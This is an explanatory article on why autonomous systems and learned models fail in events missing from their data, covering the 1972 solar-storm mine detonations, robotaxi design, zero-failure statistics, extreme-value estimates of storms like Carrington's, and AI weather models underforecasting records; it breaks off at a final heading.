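# How autonomous systems fail in unprecedented events, and what historical data cannot teach them

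## What makes an event unprecedented for a machine

An autonomous system can act with little or no human supervision. Examples include robotaxis, satellites, flight computers and, in practice, forecasting models whose output feeds directly into other machines. Engineers build these systems largely from a record, the stored observations of past events that a system learns from or an analyst uses to estimate risk. An event is unprecedented when its size, combination of parts or underlying mechanism has no counterpart in that record. The problem predates machine learning, and a naval weapon of the 1970s provides a simple example.

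### The sea mines of August 1972

On 4 August 1972 the crew of a US Navy aircraft near Hon La, off North Vietnam, saw 20 to 25 explosions in a minefield within about 30 seconds. *Massive Solar Eruptions 'Probably' Detonated Dozens of US Sea Mines in Vietnam War* (Brett Carter, 2018) describes the Navy's investigation. The mines had self-destruct timers, but the earliest setting still had 30 days to run. Many also had a magnetic sensor and fired when it registered a change in the magnetic field like the one a passing steel ship causes. Investigators consulted space scientists near Boulder, Colorado, and the Navy concluded with "a high degree of probability" that a solar storm had set the mines off.

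The number of mines that exploded is less certain. *Powerful solar storm likely detonated mines during Vietnam War* (Griffin, 2018) cites Delores Knipp, the University of Colorado researcher who revived the case that year with colleagues in the journal *Space Weather*, as saying the Navy found that more than 4,000 had detonated. Space Weather Archive's *Space Weather in Wartime* (2018) quotes the same figure from a Navy mine specialist's memoir. But *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018), published by Knipp's own university, CU Boulder, says only that the naval report describes dozens of detonations, "and maybe more". The strongest evidence is for the two dozen explosions that the aircrew saw.

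If the Navy's explanation is right, the mines worked as designed. The sensor registered a change in the magnetic field and triggered the firing circuit. The design assumed that such a change meant a ship, which was sound as long as only ships could produce one. An inspection of the mines for faults would have found none. Carter notes that scientists already knew solar activity disturbs the Earth's field, but nobody was sure that it could detonate a mine.

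The Sun disturbs the Earth in three main ways. A solar flare is a burst of electromagnetic radiation, including X-rays, that arrives at the speed of light. It disrupts the ionosphere, the electrically conducting layer of the upper atmosphere, so long-range radio fails on the sunlit side of the planet. A solar radiation storm consists of protons and electrons that an eruption has accelerated. According to the US National Weather Service, the energetic protons arrive between half an hour and several hours after the eruption. They reach satellites, astronauts and, mainly near the poles, the atmosphere and high-flying aircraft. A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field. The largest ones begin when a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of magnetised gas from the Sun, hits that field, usually two or three days after leaving the Sun. The effects can last for days and include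 currents in power lines and pipelines on the ground. NOAA, the US agency that forecasts space weather, rates each of the three on its own scale from 1 to 5.

All three occurred in August 1972. The flare blacked out radio within minutes, and the storms damaged solar panels on satellites. Scientific American's *A Solar Storm Detonated U.S. Navy Mines During the Vietnam War* reports that, in addition to the mines detonating, automatic Air Force sensors switched on and falsely indicated a nuclear explosion somewhere on Earth.

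An event recorded by one profession can still be unprecedented to another. Many of this storm's effects were little known afterwards. The Navy's report stayed classified until about 1990, and engineers published the effects on power grids in journals that space scientists did not read. As a result, according to CU Boulder, many solar observers considered the storm routine.

### From sensors to action

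A robotaxi has many kinds of sensor and many rules, while a magnetic mine has one of each, but both follow much the same sequence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides this sequence into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors capture signals from the surroundings. Perception software turns these signals into things the system can reason about, such as a cyclist or a red light. Planning software predicts what may happen next and picks a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out.

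Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, says its cars use cameras for colours and signs, lidar (ranging by laser) for the shape of the scene, and radar for speed and for seeing through rain, fog or dust. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the system processes these inputs. One neural network quickly fuses them into a list of objects and their properties, while a slower vision-language model, which handles images together with text, interprets rare or odd scenes. A further network uses both outputs to predict how other road users will behave and generate a trajectory, the path that the car proposes to follow. A separate layer checks the trajectory before the car acts on it. Other companies also use vision-language models, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*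 finds close parallels in how Tesla and the British firm Wayve describe their systems.

Past experience enters this sequence at several points. Before the car is on the road, training data set the internal numbers of its neural networks. Waymo once relied heavily on logs of human driving, and now has far more from its driverless cars. It adds simulated driving, in which the software receives rewards or penalties for what it does. While the car is moving, it also uses maps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls them a "prior", an expectation about the street that the sensors can correct. Using maps this way leaves more computing power for whatever is new or in motion.

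The checking layer applies fixed rules, testing each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as partly learned, so not all of the software that applies the rules is fixed. The laws of physics will still hold in an unprecedented event, but that protects less than it may seem to, because a path can obey both physics and the traffic code and still lead somewhere no sensible driver would go.

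Remote staff give approvals or clarifications when a vehicle meets a confusing situation, according to the *Remote Assistance Investigation Report* from Senator Markey's office, which covers seven American operators. They advise but do not steer, and *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Interaksyon, reports that the cars can reject their suggestions. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) put the number on duty in February 2026 at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for roughly 43 cars. That ratio is adequate only if cars get confused at different times, and in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 many got confused at once.

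### Outside the data and outside the specification

The conditions in which anyone has grounds to trust an autonomous system have two boundaries, one set by the data and the other by a document, and the two don't match.

A model's training examples are a sample from a joint probability distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), called the training distribution, where *x* is what the sensors deliver and *y* is the correct interpretation of it. Developers measure the model's accuracy on unseen examples from the same distribution. If it interprets 99 per cent of them correctly, that figure estimates its accuracy only for that distribution. Hodge and colleagues point out that developers often assume that training, testing and live data all come from one distribution, and they call this the closed-world assumption. An input is out-of-distribution when it is so unlike the training data that the measured accuracy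 no longer applies. The model may still interpret such inputs correctly, but nobody knows how often.

The two parts of the distribution can shift separately. When a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night, *p*(*x*) changes because the inputs are different, but *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each interpretation given the input, stays the same because a pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian. With the sea mines, the meaning of the input changed. The storm's signal was equivalent to a ship's to the sensor, but the correct interpretation had gone from "ship" to "no ship". A monitor that compares new inputs with past ones can catch the nighttime images, but it would have had little evidence of the change in the minefield.

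The other boundary is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker specifies that the system will work. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules on automated driving, lists what a manufacturer would have to describe: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users. The UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

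Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to show how a system's design domain can differ from what its model has learned. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain of a car for the European market, and the maker has promised nothing about it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, and the maker has promised that the car will cope with it, but the model may not have learned it from the handful of training images in which it appears. The model can also miss a particular sign despite ample data, because the training procedure optimizes the overall score. Conversely, a street just outside a permitted service area may look like every street inside it.

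The dangerous unprecedented events are those that fall inside a system's specification but outside its data. A car can detect fairly easily that it has left its permitted area or that night has fallen, but it has no such simple test for a scene that meets every written condition and resembles nothing in its training. The specification also covers only the variables its writers thought to include. Any list of operating conditions for the mines would presumably have given water depth and target size, and a mine off Hon La on 4 August would have satisfied it.

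### Three kinds of novelty

Events can be missing from historical data in different ways, and the differences matter in practice because a fix for one kind of novelty may not help with another.

Some events take a known quantity beyond its recorded range. Hodge and colleagues give the example of rain or fog heavier than the maximum the designers anticipated. Engineers don't know how high the quantity can go or how the machine will behave at that level, but they know which quantity matters and can measure it. They can therefore choose a design event (a hypothetical event that the system must withstand) more extreme than any on record, test up to it, and set a threshold at which the system stops operating. Someone has to decide how extreme the design event should be. Ryan French (2026), in *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids*, explains that planners of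 a British government-funded study took "worst case" to mean a solar event expected every 100 to 200 years, reasoning that preparing for a once-in-a-million-years event is not worthwhile.

An alarm also has to monitor the right quantity. Scientists commonly measure geomagnetic storms with an index on which more negative values mean stronger storms. Carter notes that the August 1972 storm reached only −125 nanotesla on this index, compared with −383 for a storm in October 2003. Yet the cloud of gas that caused the 1972 storm reached Earth from the Sun in a record 14.6 hours. An alarm set on this index at the level of the great storms would not have gone off when the mines exploded.

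In other cases every part is familiar but the combination is new. Waymo describes a vehicle on fire in the road with the lanes beside it clear. Software may have processed vehicles, smoke and open lanes many times, and a planner that looks for free space will find it in those lanes. The danger comes from how close they are to the fire. Thresholds on individual readings don't help, because no single reading needs to be extreme. A fleet can't collect every combination by driving either, since just 100 separate conditions give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Engineers have to search for the harmful ones, in simulation or by working out how one part affects another. In the car, Waymo relies on the vision-language model, whose general knowledge about fire can prompt the planner to take another route or turn round. The company presents this as an illustration of the design and gives no success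 rate.

The mines are another example, because magnetic sensors and solar storms were both well understood, but no one had considered how the storms would affect the sensors. Raising the magnetic threshold would have been a poor solution because the mines would also have missed more ships. Space Weather Archive reports that the Navy instead rushed to introduce mines that required a seismic or acoustic trigger as well as a magnetic one. The second trigger helps rule out solar storms, which make no engine noise, and also guards against other sources of magnetic disturbance, including ones nobody has listed.

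The hardest cases involve a mechanism that nobody yet knows about. Observers in the nineteenth century recorded bursts of strong swinging in compass needles and called them geomagnetic storms, but the National Weather Service notes that the cause remained unexplained until the discovery of the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun, in the twentieth century. A compass maker in 1850 could have tested his instrument against every combination of iron, vibration and cold without discovering the solar wind. Simulation has the same limit, because a simulator contains only the processes that its builders programmed or that it learned from data. Designers can still use protection that does not depend on knowing the cause: instruments that work on different physical principles, a check on whether they agree, and a fallback, meaning whatever the system does when it can no longer carry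 out its task normally. A navigator who distrusts the needle, for example, can steer by a star without any theory of the Sun. Such protection also interrupts the work for harmless disagreements, and it requires a safe fallback, which is harder to provide for an aircraft that has to keep flying than for a car that can often pull over.

The way in which an event is new depends on what people know at the time. The geomagnetic storm was a new mechanism to the compass maker and a new combination to the designers of the mines. A power company today has procedures for such storms, so for it the novelty is mostly a matter of size. Designers can misjudge which kind of novelty they face, most likely by treating every unprecedented event as a larger version of an old one, because size is the only kind for which past records provide a starting figure.

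## What a record can say about events it does not contain

The usual evidence that a machine is safe is a long run without accidents. It is easy to calculate an upper limit on the accident rate from such a run, but the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that one trial doesn't influence another. An unprecedented event usually violates at least one of these assumptions.

### The rule of three

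Suppose a machine fails with the same unknown probability *p* in every trial. The probability of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, such a run would be very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against large values. By convention, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

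Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for any *n* above 30 and credit it to Hanley. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular disaster can rule out a rate above roughly 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but a rate of 2 per cent remains quite possible.

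The bound is a pessimistic limit, and treating it as an estimate causes trouble. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that deliberately conservative upper bounds may make later calculations misleading. Suppose a device has ten parts, any of which can stop it, and engineers test each part 1,000 times without a failure. Each part has an upper bound of 0.3 per cent, and the ten bounds add up to 3 per cent for the device. But that total assumes that every part fails at its upper-bound rate, and all ten would then be extremely unlikely to pass every test. The correct bound for the device is still about 0.3 per cent. A buyer who relied on the sum might prefer a rival device with one part, only 300 failure-free tests and a bound of 1 per cent. The paper recommends putting all available information into a prior, a probability distribution for *p* that the analyst sets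 before seeing the data, and carrying the full uncertainty through to the decision.

### Test miles and test hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, so the same test for injuries would need only 3.9 million miles.

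Even 275 million miles of driving would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles to demonstrate that the cars are 20 per cent safer, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Demonstrating a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles. They conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone, and recommend adding simulation, scenario testing and pilot studies.

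A decade later, one company has covered about the first of these distances. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The human benchmark has barely changed. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. But Waymo's miles include at least one death. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7. Even if this were the only death, the upper bound would be about 1.75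 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human average.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths, and it suggests the cars are safer than human drivers. Clubic reports that Waymo counts 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in five metropolitan areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, found 81 per cent fewer per mile in its own study of 50 million miles. Waymo's figures cover city streets only and depend on how it reconstructs the human benchmark. Still, a record of this length is quite informative about crashes that happen every week. It contains too few deaths for a separate comparison of death rates, and Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't attempt one.

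Aircraft computers have far stricter targets. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes the best-known one, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

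Testing many copies of a system at once still takes too long to measure very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, which is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

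Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults appear early and programmers remove them, so the remaining faults are rare and each repair improves the program less. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so failure-free hours from before the repair no longer count fully as evidence of the program's reliability. The same objection applies to Waymo's total, because the company changed its software while accumulating it.

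They also turn a clean run into a forecast. If failures arrive at a constant unknown rate, and the observer starts with a particular mathematical form of complete ignorance about it, then after *t*₀ failure-free hours the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, and there was no earlier reason for confidence in it, its chance of lasting another *t*₀ hours is one half. For a 95 per cent chance, the forecast can extend only a nineteenth as far as the past run, so 1,000 hours without failure justify that much confidence in the next 53. Engineers who want more must have good reasons for confidence before the test begins. In one example, an observer who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed it at the start.

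### When one event hits the whole fleet

Adding up the miles driven by many cars makes sense when the cars fail independently. If the danger is misjudging a cyclist, two cars driving for an hour each provide about as much evidence as one car driving for two hours. But a citywide power cut or a solar storm that disturbs satellite navigation affects every car in the area on the same day, as the San Francisco blackout did in December 2025. If 4,000 cars drive for a year, they accumulate 4,000 car-years of driving but only one year of evidence about such events.

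A record without deaths can be much weaker evidence of safety when deaths come in rare, large events than when they come one at a time. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Clubic, a pace of 200 million a year. If some event caused 100 deaths across a fleet of that size once every 20 years on average, the long-run average would be five deaths a year, or 2.5 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Yet the chance of five years and a billion miles passing without the event would be 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If the same number of deaths came one at a time and independently, the chance of a billion miles without a death would be about one in 70 billion. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore wrongly conclude from the clean record that the fleet was far safer than human drivers.

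A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two cars on the same day. A fleet of *m* cars is then worth

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent cars as evidence about the failure rate. With 4,000 cars and a correlation of just 0.01, the fleet is worth about 98. Adding cars can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which here is 100. For an event that always hits everyone, ρ is 1 and only calendar time counts. Ten years without such an event leave an upper bound of 26 per cent a year, whatever the size of the fleet.

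Designers who build backups into a single machine face the same difficulty. Butler and Finelli consider a computer that runs several separately written versions of a program and chooses its output by majority vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, any two of them will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overrate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Butler and Finelli support this worry with an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict.

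Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for every version of a program, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. This also applies to robotaxi fleets, which have even less protection than a system with several versions because their cars typically run copies of the same software. The American telephone network had a similar weakness. Its switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990, when a software fault common to many switches spread disruption from one to the next.

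### Return periods

For natural hazards, the trials are usually years. An event with a return period of 100 years has a 1 per cent probability in any given year, and it can occur twice in a decade or not occur for three centuries. Some AI weather models have learned from a 39-year archive (1979 to 2017). If years are independent, the probability that a 39-year record from one place contains no 100-year event is 0.99³⁹, or about 68 per cent. A global archive will contain such events for some places, but a solar storm affects the whole planet at once, so for solar storms there is only one series of years to learn from.

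If the event did not occur in those 39 years, an analyst using the rule of three can exclude only return periods shorter than about 13 years. If it occurred once, an analyst who simply counts would call it a 39-year event and exaggerate the danger. By the same rule, a record must cover about 300 years to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one 100-year event. Few instruments have run that long, so analysts have to infer the frequency of the largest events from the frequency of smaller ones.

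### The shape of the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such inferences. The analyst picks a high threshold and considers only the amounts by which observations exceed it. For a very wide class of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, these excesses approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that an excess is greater than *y* is

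(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ, the scale parameter, sets the typical size of an excess, and ξ, the shape parameter, determines how quickly larger ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−*y*/σ), and each equal increase in size divides the probability by the same factor. When ξ is positive, the probability eventually falls much more slowly, like a power of the size, so enormous events stay possible. When ξ is negative, no event can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|.

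An invented example shows how much depends on ξ. Suppose five storms a decade exceed 250 nanotesla on the geomagnetic index, ignoring its minus sign, and σ is 100. Researchers often use 850 nanotesla for a storm like that of 1859, the most famous on record.

| Shape parameter ξ | Share of these storms above 350 | Share above 850 | Chance of at least one above 850 in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
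| 0 | 37% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 3.2% | 15% |

The three curves are close together at 350 nanotesla, where there would be plenty of data, but at 850 their estimates range from impossible to more than one in seven. Sixty years of observations would supply about 30 storms above the threshold. With the usual method of fitting the curve, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of those storms. If the true ξ is zero, 30 storms give a standard error of 0.18 and a 95 per cent margin of about 0.36 either way, which includes the value of ξ in every row of the table. Halving that margin would take four times as many storms, or 240 years of observations.

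Lowering the threshold gives the analyst more data, but ordinary storms then dominate the estimate, and the theory supports a good fit only for high thresholds. The method also assumes that the same process produces moderate and extreme events. If a different mechanism produces the events above some level, no amount of data from below that level will reveal it.

### Estimates for a storm like that of 1859

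The storm of September 1859 is known as the Carrington event, after the English astronomer who observed the flare that preceded it. The modern index of storm strength starts in 1957, so researchers have to reconstruct the 1859 value from old magnetic readings, and their estimates range from about 850 to 1,760 nanotesla.

*On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events* (Riley, 2012) estimated the chance of another Carrington-like storm at about 12 per cent per decade, using 850 nanotesla as the criterion. *Probability Estimation of a Carrington-like Geomagnetic Storm* (Moriña et al., 2019) estimated it at 0.46 to 1.88 per cent per decade. The first estimate implies a return period of about 80 years, and the second implies one of roughly 530 to 2,200 years.

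Much of the gap comes from what each study assumes about the tail. Riley found that the frequency of storms falls as a power of their strength and assumed that this pattern continues beyond the data, which corresponds to a positive ξ. In the model of Moriña and colleagues, the typical waiting time grows exponentially with storm strength, much as it does when ξ is zero. In the invented example, the choice of tail alone produces a similar gap, 15 per cent against 1.2 per cent.

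The historical record can't settle which rate is right. At Riley's rate, the chance of no comparable storm between 1859 and 2026 would be about 12 per cent, though some researchers think the storm of May 1921 was comparable. At the lower rates, the chance of at least one such storm in roughly 180 years of magnetic measurements would be between 8 and 29 per cent. Either outcome would be only mildly surprising. Riley's rate is better known, but the estimate should be a range that covers both his rate and the lower ones.

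The disagreement matters to designers. The British planners mentioned earlier defined the worst case as an event expected once every 100 to 200 years. By Riley's estimate, a storm like that of 1859 is slightly milder than this, so a system built for the worst case should survive it. By the other estimate, such a storm is far more severe than they planned for. Over 30 years of service, a system has a 32 per cent chance of encountering one on the first estimate and a 1 to 6 per cent chance on the second.

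Tree rings extend the record by thousands of years, though they record a different quantity. Energetic particles that hit the atmosphere produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and trees store it in that year's ring. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported a sharp jump in carbon-14 in Japanese cedars from 774 to 775. Researchers later found other jumps, including one from 993 to 994 and a larger one about 14,300 years ago. Most researchers attribute these jumps to solar particle storms at least ten times as strong as any that instruments have measured.

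A maximum for particle storms based on the instrumental record would have been much too low. Tree rings do not provide a maximum for geomagnetic storms, however, because an eruption can produce both kinds of storm, with one extreme and the other moderate. The 1859 geomagnetic storm, for example, left no clear trace in tree rings.

### Types of event that nobody has listed

Both the rule of three and extreme value theory require the analyst to name the event in advance. Without this requirement, the Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of a type nobody has seen. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

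Suppose an operator has 200 incident reports that fall into 60 types, and 24 of these types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new type is 24/200, or 12 per cent. This estimate comes from setting aside each report in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 199, which it does not for 24 of the 200 reports.

More data may lower the estimate only slowly. If the operator collects another 200 reports and the number of types seen only once rises to 40, the estimate is still 10 per cent. A company can track the estimate as its fleet grows, and if it stops falling, more driving of the same kind is unlikely to reveal all the remaining types of event soon.

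The estimate gives the probability of something new, but not what it will be or how much harm it will do. It also depends on how people sort the reports. An operator who files everything under "sensor problem" or "road problem" will have no type that appears only once, so the estimate will be zero. The estimate also assumes that the next report comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which is false if a single storm generates 500 reports overnight.

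### Hazards and their consequences

Even a complete list of past solar storms, with their exact strengths, would record only the hazard. A storm's effects also depend on what people have built by the time it arrives. When a storm struck in 1859, the largest electrical system was the telegraph, and there were no satellites, power grids or aircraft. The storm drove currents through the wires, shocked some operators and disrupted telegraph traffic. A few American operators found that they could disconnect their batteries and send messages on the storm's current alone.

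The risk to a machine is the probability of a hazard multiplied by the damage it would cause, and the two factors have records of different lengths. For solar storms, magnetic readings go back to the first half of the nineteenth century and tree rings much further. The record of damage starts over with each new technology, and again when engineers connect technologies that used to be separate. The risk from solar storms can therefore grow rapidly during a quiet century, even if the Sun does not change.

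Littlewood and Strigini describe the equivalent problem in software. The same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and when they wrote, engineers had no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. The first GPS satellite went into orbit in 1978, and no geomagnetic storm as strong as that of 1859 has struck since. With *n* = 0 trials of satellite navigation in such a storm, the rule of three gives no upper bound on the probability of failure.

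## How learned models behave beyond their training data

A learned model produces an output even for an event on which there is no data, whereas a statistician can decline to put a limit on the risk. The model's output usually looks as precise as any other. It depends on the form of the model and how its developers trained it. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where learned models can be compared with physics-based models that forecast the same events.

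### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its average error on the training examples. The usual measure is the mean squared error,

(1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)²

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's output for example *i* and *y*ᵢ is the correct value. Every term in the sum refers to an example in the data. Two models that agree on all *n* examples get the same score, even if they differ wildly elsewhere. The choice between them therefore depends on the architecture of the network and on the way the training procedure searches for a solution.

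A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so its output is made of straight pieces joined at kinks. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of an idealised two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line in any direction away from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

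Suppose such a network learns *y* = *x*² from examples with *x* between 0 and 10. The curve has a slope of 20 at *x* = 10. If the network continues at about that slope, it will predict roughly 300 at *x* = 20, where the correct value is 400. More examples between 0 and 10 would improve its test score without correcting this error.

These networks can extrapolate a linear relationship if the training data cover every direction. Xu and colleagues point out that this condition fails when some combinations of features are missing, for example if every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert. Building the right kind of curve into the network also helps. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated a quadratic function well, but a four-layer version did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers. Good extrapolation thus required the designer to know something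 about the relationship in advance.

### The pull toward familiar values

Learned weather models tend to forecast extremes that are too mild, partly because they are often trained to minimise squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If there is an 80 per cent chance of 30°C next Friday and a 20 per cent chance of 40°C, that forecast is 32°C. If the temperature then reaches 40°C, the forecast is 8 degrees too low, even though no other forecast had a lower expected squared error. At longer lead times, the possible outcomes spread out and their average moves closer to ordinary weather.

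Squared error also penalises a sharp feature twice when the forecast puts it in the wrong place. Suppose a storm brings winds of 20 metres per second to one grid cell, but the forecast puts them in the cell next door. The squared error is 400 in each cell, or 800 in total. A forecast of no wind in either cell would have scored 400, and a forecast of 10 metres per second in both would have scored 200. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes this double penalty as a reward for smoothing.

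Rare events also have little effect on a model's average error. If the error is ten times its usual size in one case out of 10,000, the mean squared error rises by about 1 per cent. A developer could easily miss that increase, or accept it in exchange for slightly better forecasts of everyday weather.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Physics-based weather models calculate the next state of the atmosphere from equations of motion. AI weather models learn how one state follows another, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They have done very well on average scores. Messori and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

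*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage holds outside the training range. The study compared GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each of 244,450 land grid cells outside Antarctica. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

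About one in 1,100 of that year's cell readings was a heat record. Neighbouring cells are counted separately, so many of these records come from the same heatwave, and the sample contains far fewer independent events than records. A monthly record can also be an ordinary temperature for the year as a whole, such as springlike warmth in February.

Across all weather in 2020, the AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and all except Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The AI models also forecast too few records. The pattern was the same in 2018 and in a comparison with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use.

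The AI models generally forecast hot records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Their errors resembled those of a forecast that could never exceed the old record, which would be at least 1 degree too low when the weather broke the record by 1 degree and at least 5 degrees too low when it broke the record by 5. Zhang and colleagues call this limit a soft cap because the models do sometimes forecast records. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records of any size and underestimated large heat and wind records only mildly.

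### The forecaster's dilemma

Choosing test cases by their outcomes can favour forecasters who exaggerate. In the earlier example, someone who forecast 40°C every Friday would score perfectly on the days that reached 40°C, while the best average forecast would look 8 degrees too low. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Because of it, errors on record-breaking events cannot, by themselves, show that HRES is the better model.

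Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether HRES was exaggerating. The errors over all weather gave no sign that it did so in general. The team also measured precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. Exaggeration raises recall but lowers precision. To compare the models fairly, the team raised or lowered each model's forecasts by varying amounts and plotted the precision and recall at each setting. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall for all three kinds of record.

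Another check avoided the dilemma by selecting cases according to the forecasts. It used only cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. This sample was much smaller and excluded every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, so the check could measure how accurate the forecasts of records were but not how often a model missed a record.

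These checks make it unlikely that HRES did better simply by exaggerating extremes, but they don't settle whether the test suited what the AI models were trained to do. *Beyond the record* (2026) points out that the three AI models were deterministic, so each gave a single forecast and did not learn the full range of outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of the average will underestimate events selected for being extreme. The paper argues that a fairer test would check whether a model assigns a meaningful probability to a record-breaking event.

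### Tests of probabilistic forecasts

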